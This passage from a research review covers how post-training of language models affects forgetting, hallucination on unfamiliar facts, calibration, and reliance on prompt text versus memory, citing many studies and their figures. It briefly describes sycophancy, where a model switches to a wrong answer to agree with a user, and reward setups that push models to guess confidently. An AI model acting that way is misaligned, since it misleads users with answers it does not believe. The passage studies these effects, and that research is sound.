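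In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty cannot be the main reason for the advantage. They attribute it to on-policy data, which are responses the model generates as it trains. Instruction tuning on correct responses that the model had written before training still caused forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each pass over the data greatly reduced the forgetting.

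An experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues helps explain why on-policy data works. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task was to tell odd from even, so any even label counted as correct for an even digit.

Suppose that, given an image of a 4, the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.2 to "8", and 0.3 in total to the odd digits. The nearest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and scales the other two probabilities up to 0.71 and 0.29. The reweighting formula gives this distribution when β is very small, and its divergence from the original is $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.36. If the training data happens to label every such image "8", the network must put all its probability on "8", which is also always correct but has a much larger divergence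 of 1.61.

Reinforcement learning tended to find the nearby solution because it started from labels the network already gave. When the researchers calculated the nearest correct distribution and used it for ordinary supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, and for 71% in their language models. As Lambert points out, it is surprising that a measurement on the new task alone predicts losses on old ones. Developers can therefore estimate forgetting without testing everything the model used to do.

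These results agree with *Sparse but Critical*, where RLVR changed fewer predictions than instruction tuning. But all the language models in both studies of forgetting had already been instruction-tuned. The studies show that reinforcement learning preserves more of the model it starts from, whose outputs may differ from those of the original base model.

A model can also lose some of its patterns while staying close to the starting model. Removing the rarest 2% of a model's responses to a prompt and scaling up the rest gives a divergence of only $\log(1/0.98)$, or 0.02. Scores on benchmarks that grade one answer per question would barely change, but those rare responses may include the only correct solutions to a hard problem. Even a complete switch to a style that the model used 28% of the time, as in *Echo Chamber*, can give a divergence as small as 1.27 for a whole response.

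## Does post-training make factual answers more or less true to what the model knows?

Post-training mostly reuses what pretraining taught, but the chat model's factual answers may not match what it learned. A model may have learned the right answer and give a different one, or it may answer a question it learned nothing about. If the model never learned a fact, "I don't know" best matches its knowledge. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

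### Training on facts the model never learned

Suppose an instruction-tuning set pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County", which the base model doesn't associate with Benedict. Training can lower the loss on this example by making the model memorise the fact, or by making it more likely to answer any such question with a plausible place name. The second change would carry over to other questions and teach the model to assert things it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this conjecture, which they credit to Schulman, Goldberg and others. Much of the later work builds on their experiment.

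They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They first asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. They recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled answers for each prompt, then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
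|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers are ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% |

A model might still produce an answer labelled "unknown" if given more attempts. But the model answered at most 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly after fine-tuning on any single category, so the label seems mostly accurate.

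They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, regardless of how long training lasted.

This could have happened simply because those sets contained fewer known facts. To check, the researchers removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. After 50 passes over the data, the model trained on the full set did worse than the model trained on the known examples alone, which shows that the unknown examples did harm. The gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

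### Why stopping early limits the harm

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Training without the unknown examples gave almost the same accuracy at that point.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to the results of all their runs:

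$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}.$$

Accuracy is in per cent, $N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two variables are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned to answer. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by $8.3\times0.5$, or about 4.2 points. In the run with this mixture, accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early works because it leaves most of the unknown examples unlearned. Early stopping is harder to apply to a real instruction-tuning set, where different tasks may have different best stopping points.

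Longer training on only unknown facts also cut the model's accuracy on highly known questions from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8%. With only maybe-known facts, that accuracy stayed at 97.5%. Training on maybe-known facts also gave higher overall accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5% with early stopping), apparently because it taught the model to retrieve facts it knew less well.

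Li, Fu and colleagues (*Gradual Learning*, 2024) found something similar in Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They fine-tuned both models only on maybe-known facts and then sorted all the facts again. About 3% of Qwen's unknown facts and 8% of Llama's had become at least maybe known, although none of them were in the training data. But 21% of Qwen's highly known facts and 14% of Llama's had become less reliable. Some of these changes are random variation between the two rounds of testing, but a repeat test without fine-tuning suggested that training caused a significant part of them.

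### What a model answers when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how fine-tuning affects answers to questions beyond a model's knowledge. They reasoned that when a model cannot connect a question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by predicting answers that are common among such examples. If it uses a single distribution $P$ for the whole set $U$ of unfamiliar examples, the best choice is

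$$P_U=\arg\min_P\Big(-\sum_{i\in U}\log P(y_i)\Big),$$

which gives each answer its frequency in $U$. This is the model's best blind guess.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached a 50/50 split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

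The blind guess can also be "I don't know". The researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data with "I don't know", and the resulting model gave this response more often the less familiar a question was. When they instead replaced the answers to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model gave the response about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. To teach a model to admit ignorance when it should, developers therefore need to know which training questions are beyond its knowledge.

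Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on a training set that was half unknown. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model that always answered. The replacement removed more than half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by about seven percentage points. Longer training also no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

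Reinforcement learning has a similar effect through the reward. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $q$, answering earns an average of

$$2q-3(1-q)=5q-3.$$

In one version, declining to answer earned −3, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing was never worse than declining. In the other, declining earned 0, so answering was worthwhile only when $q$ was above 0.6. Consistent with the theory, the first model guessed more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined more often. The usual RLVR reward should also encourage guessing, since a wrong guess scores no lower than declining.

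### A habit of guessing or interference between facts

A habit of guessing explains why a model invents answers to unfamiliar questions, but it is less clear why it would make the model forget facts it knows well. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute this forgetting to interference between similar facts. They reproduced the original result on newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

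To explain how interference could cause this, they describe the model's factual memory as a matrix that turns a vector for the subject (its key, $k$) into a score for each possible answer. Learning a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for another subject $h$ by approximately

$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output vectors for the two answers, and $\bar u$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap. Suppose the model learns that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, Greece's score rises for Milan too. Once it passes Italy's score, the model gives the wrong country for Milan.

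The researchers tested this by teaching the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but with identifiers it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale. Mixtures of the two caused intermediate drops. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew from 2.1 points for pure identifiers to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities.

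Kaplan and colleagues argue that a general habit of asserting unfamiliar facts would have done similar damage in every case. This argument doesn't fully rule out a habit, because the model might have learned to guess only about subjects that resemble the training examples. The model's hidden states provide stronger evidence. Those for real places drifted by about 11% after training on realistic names and by about 5% after training on identifiers.

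The two explanations are compatible, since Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of known facts, while Kang and colleagues studied what happens as questions become less familiar. Interference between similar subjects doesn't easily explain why, in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, accuracy also fell on seven kinds of relation that were absent from the training data. The effect was smaller than for relations in the training data, with a coefficient of −3.0 for unknown facts compared with −8.3. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that errors spread from the task with new facts to other tasks, and that adding a small amount of known material at the end of training reduced these errors.

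If interference causes the forgetting, developers should be able to prevent it without giving up the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

They also fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-tuning dataset. Accuracy on a set of factual questions was 82.0% before fine-tuning, 79.5% after ordinary instruction tuning and 85.2% after self-distillation, which also scored slightly higher on a test of response quality. So instruction tuning on the same data could make recall slightly worse or slightly better, depending on the training method. Interference may also explain the poorer recall that Khalil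 and Mourad found in the instruction-tuned gemma-3-27b, but they did not test for it.

### Matching the training examples to the model's knowledge

Developers can also put the missing fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to produce it from memory. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Learning or Self-aligning?* with multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law that the base model had answered wrongly. They had GPT-3.5 write out the knowledge needed for each question and added it to the prompt. Across three models, average accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 35.6% to 42.8%.

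In another experiment, Ren and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the training data with the base model's own wrong answers. Models trained on these wrong answers scored 5 to 10 points higher on average than models trained on the correct ones. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning works best when it preserves what the model already believes. Another possible explanation is that the correct answers taught the model to avoid whichever option it favoured, since its preferred option was always wrong in that set. A mixture of the two kinds of answer usually worked best, so complete agreement with the model's beliefs wasn't ideal.

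In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested real instruction data with long answers. They split each training response into separate claims and asked Qwen3-4B-Base five questions about each factual claim, sampling two answers per question. They counted a claim as known if the answers to at least two questions agreed with it and no more than two questions produced a contradiction.

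They then made three versions of the training set in which all, half or none of these factual claims were known. The versions had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. They asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
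| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Making half the claims unknown reduced accuracy almost as much as making all of them unknown. This doesn't directly contradict Gekhman and colleagues' linear formula, which counts the unknown facts a model has learned rather than those in its training set. The three versions also differed in the number of claims per training response.

All three training sets contained the same number of refusals, but only the model trained on the first set refused often. Kang and colleagues' account suggests that this is because of how each set handled questions the model couldn't answer. Every response to such questions in the first set was a refusal, while most in the other two asserted something.

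The first model was more accurate but gave 37% fewer supported claims than the second. It may also have refused mainly when it knew little about a person, which would make the remaining biographies more accurate without improving its recall. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues trained a model on the base model's own responses, which might be expected to contain only what it knows. This didn't improve accuracy, since a base model's responses can also contain invented claims.

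### When the preferred answer is wrong

Instruction tuning can teach a model to state unknown facts, and preference optimisation can make it stop giving answers it knows. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 80% of the time when asked for Australia's capital and "Sydney" 20% of the time. If the reward favours the Sydney response by $2\beta$, perhaps because it sounds more confident, the reweighting formula changes the odds for Canberra from 4 to

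$$4\times e^{-2}\approx0.54,$$

which is a probability of 35%. The model now usually gives the wrong answer, although it has learned nothing new about Australia.

The same can happen if raters prefer responses that agree with the user. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's opinion that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. It might still answer "Canberra" when asked neutrally for Australia's capital, but "Sydney" when the user has suggested Sydney. An ordinary factual test would miss this, so researchers need to ask the same question with and without the user's opinion.

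Reward models can also give inaccurate scores to unfamiliar claims. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, a reward model's scores for unfamiliar questions drifted towards the typical score of its unfamiliar training examples. If those examples were all correct responses, the model also gave high scores to false answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers found that scores that were too high did more harm than those that were too low. When they trained reward models not to overrate unfamiliar claims, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries more.

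In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of preference optimisation on how often seven models made false statements. All seven had already been through instruction tuning, so the results show the effect of additional training on a chat model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled each response in the preference data as factual or not, and later graded the trained models' responses from 0 to 10. The table gives the paper's hallucination rate, which is the share of responses that scored below 5.

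| Model | Before | After standard DPO | After factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in two. Some of the increases are small. All the rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that the test used 500 prompts. If so, Gemma-2-9B's increase amounts to ten responses.

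The factuality-aware method makes two changes to DPO. When the preferred response is false and the rejected one is true, it swaps them. It also strengthens the training signal for pairs in which only one response is true. Let $m$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The new loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred response is true and 0 if both responses have the same label. With a large $\lambda$ (the main experiments used 100), the loss stays high until the model strongly favours the true response.

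Swapping the mislabelled pairs lowered Qwen2-7B's rate under standard DPO from 0.238 to 0.176, slightly below its starting rate. This suggests that much of the harm came from preferences for false responses rather than from DPO itself. But the researchers had added invented falsehoods to the preference data and balanced the combinations of true and false responses. Preferences for false responses may therefore have been more common than in ordinary data, which would exaggerate the harm from standard DPO.

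Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and graded the results, so the trained models may have learned its mistakes, though its grades correlated at 0.8 with human judgements on a sample. A multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which doesn't need a judge, gave a similar result for Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy was 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after the factuality-aware version.

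### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Preference optimisation can also affect calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 60%, about 60% of them are right. Suppose such a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and a reward model scores the likelier answer $2\beta$ higher. Preference optimisation then raises the odds of that answer from 1.5 to $1.5\times e^2$, or about 11, which is a probability of 92%. Over many such questions, the likelier answer is still right only about 60% of the time.

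Li and colleagues mention RLHF as a reason why models can be confidently wrong, but they didn't measure its effect. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *PretrainRL*, where they used DPO to try to teach facts to three base models. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 16.3% to 13.1%. The right answer was among several of the model's most likely candidates for 22.2% of questions, down from 37.1%. But when it was among them, its average probability rose from 18.6% to 42.1%. The other two models changed in the same way.

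The model had become more certain but less accurate. This isn't a full test of calibration, because the researchers didn't report the probabilities of wrong answers. DPO doesn't always impair recall, since it raised accuracy in all three models on a second set of facts, based on Wikidata.

### Improvement through refusal

The later stages of a complete post-training recipe can make factual answers more accurate. Becker and colleagues tested the publicly released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct from after each stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR). They used the biographies and WildHalu, a test with 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the number of supported claims and their share of the total.

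| Test | Stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 |
| Biographies | DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 |
| Biographies | RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 |
| WildHalu | SFT | 7 | 6,939 | about 2,000 |
| WildHalu | DPO | 25 | 7,566 | about 2,300 |
| WildHalu | RLVR | 29 | 7,235 | about 2,000 |

On the biographies, DPO removed about 40% of the unsupported claims while supported claims increased, even though the model refused many more requests. RLVR then reduced both kinds of claim, but the unsupported ones by more. On WildHalu, where the model rarely refused, the final model made about as many unsupported claims as the SFT model. The improvement seems to have come mainly from the model learning when not to answer. The test didn't include the base model, so it doesn't show whether the later stages repaired damage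 from instruction tuning or improved on what the base model could do.

These results and Chaduvula and colleagues' experiment suggest that the effect of preference optimisation depends heavily on what it rewards. It can bring answers closer to the model's knowledge if it rewards true statements and accepts refusals when the model doesn't know. It is likely to move them further away if it rewards confident answers whether or not the model knows the fact. Instruction tuning is safest when its examples ask for facts the model can already recall at least sometimes, and most harmful when the model trains on unfamiliar facts until it has memorised them.

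Becker and colleagues also tested models on questions about invented things, mixed with an equal number of answerable questions. On one of these tests, a model whose training responses contained only claims it could recall refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% for a conventionally tuned model. But 37% of its refusals were on answerable questions, compared with 32% for the conventionally tuned model.

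## Does post-training make a model rely more on the text it is given or on its memory?

The experiments so far mostly tested what a model answers from memory. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the text in the prompt contradicts that memory, as when the leaflet's figure for Lake Constance differed from the one the model had learned.

When a passage and a model's memory agree, researchers can't tell which one the answer came from. They therefore choose facts that the model probably knows, write passages that contradict them, and search the responses for each of the two answers. The share of responses that give the passage's answer measures the model's reliance on the passage. Some responses give neither answer, so lower reliance on the passage doesn't always mean higher reliance on memory. High reliance on the passage isn't necessarily good, since the passages in these tests are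 usually false.

### Reliance rises and then falls during instruction tuning

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked this score throughout instruction tuning. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three general instruction datasets. They tested the models on altered biographies of 500 real people, 400 questions about invented world events, and instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

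When Goyal and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on the Tülu dataset, its average reliance on the prompt rose from 30% to 60% early in training, then fell to about 35%. On the invented world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Reliance often peaked well before the end of the first pass over the data, while scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading test, kept improving long afterwards. They found the same rise and fall, which they call context-parametric inversion, in the other models and datasets. The tuned Llama-2-7B lost most of its early gain but still relied on the prompt slightly more, on average, than the base model did.

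The researchers first ruled out two simple explanations for the fall in reliance on the passage. The first was that the model had memorised facts from the tuning data that contradicted the test passages. Reliance on false passages about capitals still fell when they removed the 5% of examples in Alpaca, one of the datasets, that named countries or their capitals. The second was that the data contained too few passages. Reliance still fell when they kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that came with a passage, and when they trained on SQuAD, a reading dataset in which every answer appears word for word in the passage.

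Reliance on the given text depended on whether the model needed the passages in its training examples. If a passage says that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, the model can learn her instrument only by reading it, but if the passage says the same of Einstein, the model may already know. The researchers identified redundant passages by checking how well the model predicted the response without them. When they removed the quarter of Alpaca examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the passage, reliance on the text barely fell.

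They explain the rise and fall by which examples have the most effect at each point in training. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to that token's score $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=-(1-p).$$

Examples that the model already predicts well therefore have little effect. Suppose it initially gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 when it needs the passage and 0.80 when it could answer from memory. The slopes have sizes 0.95 and 0.20, so training mainly teaches it to use the passage. Afterwards the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.90, with slopes of size 0.02 and 0.10. Examples that the model could answer from memory now have five times as much effect as those that need the passage. Using memory lowers the remaining loss on the examples it could answer that way, and this reliance on memory carries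 over to prompts in which memory and passage disagree.

Goyal and colleagues prove that this can happen in a one-layer transformer over two training steps, at a suitable learning rate. This setting is much simpler than a real model, so the experiment with filtered data is better evidence for the explanation than the proof is. The theory also suggests that the problem can reinforce itself, because as the model memorises answers it first had to read in the passages, it can answer more of the training examples without them.

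### How many instruction examples depend on their context

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, estimated how often responses in instruction data depend on what the user supplied. They ran three datasets through a small tuned model and measured its attention to the user's text as it processed each response. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. With a threshold of 0.6, they classed 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT as context-dependent, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. The threshold is arbitrary, but context-dependent examples were still a minority with other choices, which gave shares between 4% and 34%. Attention is also only a rough sign of dependence.

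In their main test, which involved no conflict, they hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to retrieve it. Most of the eight official instruction-tuned models made more errors than their base versions, but errors fell when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The model could still find the sentence in the chat format, but less reliably, and its attention to the user's text was also lower.

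To counter this, Wang and colleagues added a special token to the context-dependent instructions during fine-tuning, then added it to every test prompt. They tried this with three base models on each of the three datasets. Reading scores on SQuAD were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest gain on the hidden-sentence test was for Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT, whose recall rose from 33.8% to 70.1%. But the rated quality of that model's general answers fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, perhaps because the model also picked up the style of the few examples that contained the token.

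In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of passages in the training data more directly. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three base models on instruction data, one with supporting passages and one without. On 11 tests that supplied a passage, the copies trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average. On a test of knowledge conflicts, Llama 3.1 8B followed the passage with 72.3% accuracy after training with passages and 60.7% after training without them. When the tests supplied no passage, the copies trained with passages did worse. So the same base model can become better at using supplied text or better at using what it has learned, depending on its tuning data.

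The passages in this training data mostly agreed with what the models already knew. According to Goyal and colleagues, such redundant passages should eventually weaken a model's reliance on the prompt. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues compared their models with copies trained without passages. Training on redundant passages may make a model better at using the passages it is given than training on none, though not as good as training on necessary ones would. Among single models, a roughly equal mixture of examples with and without passages gave the best balance. Using two separate models, one for prompts with a passage and one for prompts without, worked better still.

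### Short claims and claims with evidence

Goyal and colleagues tuned older models themselves, whereas *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the published base and instruction-tuned versions of three newer ones. The researchers used 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about which sport an athlete plays. For each fact, they wrote prompts that stated a false version in two ways. The terse form was a single sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The longer form added invented evidence, such as a claim that Messi had been drafted into the NBA. Every prompt ended just before the answer, and the researchers searched the next ten tokens for the true and false answers. The table shows how often each model gave the false one.

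| Model | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, tuned | Claim with evidence, base | Claim with evidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The tuned models rejected briefly stated false claims much more often than the base models did, mostly because they gave the true answer more often. For Gemma, the number of responses that gave neither the true nor the false answer rose from 0 to 48 out of 870, which accounts for only about 6 points of the 50-percentage-point difference between its base and tuned versions. When the claim came with evidence, the difference between base and tuned models almost disappeared.

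The terse prompt may overstate how much base models rely on a claim in the prompt. It gives the false sentence and then begins the same sentence again, so a base model could finish it the same way simply because repetition is likely. The longer prompt differs from the terse one in its evidence, but it also repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with an explicit question, either of which could make the false answer more likely.

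Pandere and colleagues used no chat template, so both versions of each model received the same tokens. The markers that affected Wang and colleagues' results therefore can't explain the shift. But people normally use a tuned model with its chat template, and the experiment doesn't show how these models would respond in that format.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, presenting 18 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 3,462 false claims, each worded in 19 ways. A model told that London is the capital of France counted as persuaded only if it both denied that Paris was the capital and affirmed that London was. Here too, instruction-tuned models tended to follow the claims less than base models. Larger models also tended to follow them less than smaller ones. Reminders ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals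 to authority were especially persuasive. Models were less likely to accept a claim attributed to the user's brother or one that contained "might", which is appropriate because neither wording asserts that the claim is true.

### The same attention heads with a different result

Pandere and colleagues also looked for the cause of the shift inside the models. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current position. Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that some heads in the later layers promote the answer in the prompt, while others promote the one from memory. Instruction tuning could change which heads determine the model's answer (rewiring) or how strongly the same heads affect it (gating).

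The researchers ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one's output would move the model between the two answers. With terse claims, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same in the base and tuned versions. The connections between components overlapped less. Of all the connections in either version's top 50, the two versions shared 61% for Llama, 54% for Gemma and 39% for Qwen. Under thresholds fixed in advance, Llama's connections counted as unchanged, and the results for Gemma and Qwen were ambiguous.

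They then disabled the five heads that most promoted the prompt's answer by replacing each head's output with its average. In the base models, reliance on the prompt fell by 31 points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. In the tuned models, it fell by 10, 12 and 34 points, but these models had started much lower. The drops were similar as a share of the starting level, at 46%, 64% and 95% in the base models and 38%, 55% and 92% in the tuned ones.

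The same heads therefore take part in the decision before and after tuning, which supports gating. This fits the earlier finding that post-training hardly changes where a model stores facts. There is weaker evidence that a change in these heads caused the shift in behaviour. Pandere and colleagues also scored each head's balance between prompt and memory on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score moved by less than 0.05 in every model, and in Qwen it moved very slightly towards the prompt. The cause could be in earlier layers that feed these heads. Transplanting activations between the two versions would help to locate the cause, but the researchers leave such experiments to future work.

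### When rejecting a claim is a fault

Pandere and colleagues regard rejecting an unsupported falsehood as good calibration, and it is the better response when a prompt claims in passing that Messi plays basketball. But every claim in their test was false, so a model that rejected all short claims that contradicted its memory would have done just as well. A calibrated model would also have to accept short claims that are true.

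Suppose a company moved its headquarters after the model's training data ended, and a search tool returns one sentence naming the new city. As in the test, a brief text contradicts the model's firm memory, but now the memory is wrong. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest supplying more evidence with retrieved facts. The tuned models' resistance to one-line falsehoods also gives little protection against well-written ones, since the models accepted 88% to 99% of the falsehoods that came with invented evidence.

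How much evidence should outweigh memory depends on how reliable each source is, which researchers rarely know for a real model. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, therefore trained small models from scratch on a puzzle game with known probabilities. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but some chests have changed so that only another tool works. If a share $\nu$ of chests has changed, the probability of a changed chest after the key has failed $k$ times is

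$$\pi(k)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu=0.05$, this gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching tools is the better choice above about 44%, so the ideal player switches after the second failure. The base models gave the other tool a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, as they had learned from their training data. After reinforcement learning, these probabilities were 10% and 77%. The reward had made the models rely more on memory after one failure, when staying with the same tool was better, and more on the evidence after two, when switching was better.

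This worked only if the base model already switched often enough. When switching appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions in the pretraining data, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning made switching even rarer because the key still led to rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. Real conflicts are much less clear-cut than this game, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning is not inherently biased toward memory or evidence.

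### Why studies disagree

Published estimates of how often models follow a passage that contradicts their memory vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two well-known results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, which could leave details that still fitted the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

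Models also rely less on a false text when they have answered the question before reading it. Jeripity Venkata asked five recent chat models 450 factual questions, placing a false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then read that a new source disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second setting, models followed false claims less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed 84.6% of false claims about the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about the most popular. Telling the models to use their own knowledge lowered their reliance on the false sentence from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

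These chat models accepted nearly all of the terse falsehoods when they hadn't first given an answer, whereas the tuned models in the circuit study rejected most of them, so the quality of the evidence can't be the whole explanation. The studies also differed in model size, the facts they used, and whether the prompt asked a question or began a sentence. Jeripity Venkata tested no base models, so the results don't show how post-training changed these figures.

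Whether a model should rely on the passage or its memory also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the conflict between the two the same. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than if it agreed. GPT-5.2 thus relied too much on the passage in the first task and too little in the second. Conflict made little difference to any of the six models tested when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage.

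### Training for faithfulness to supplied text

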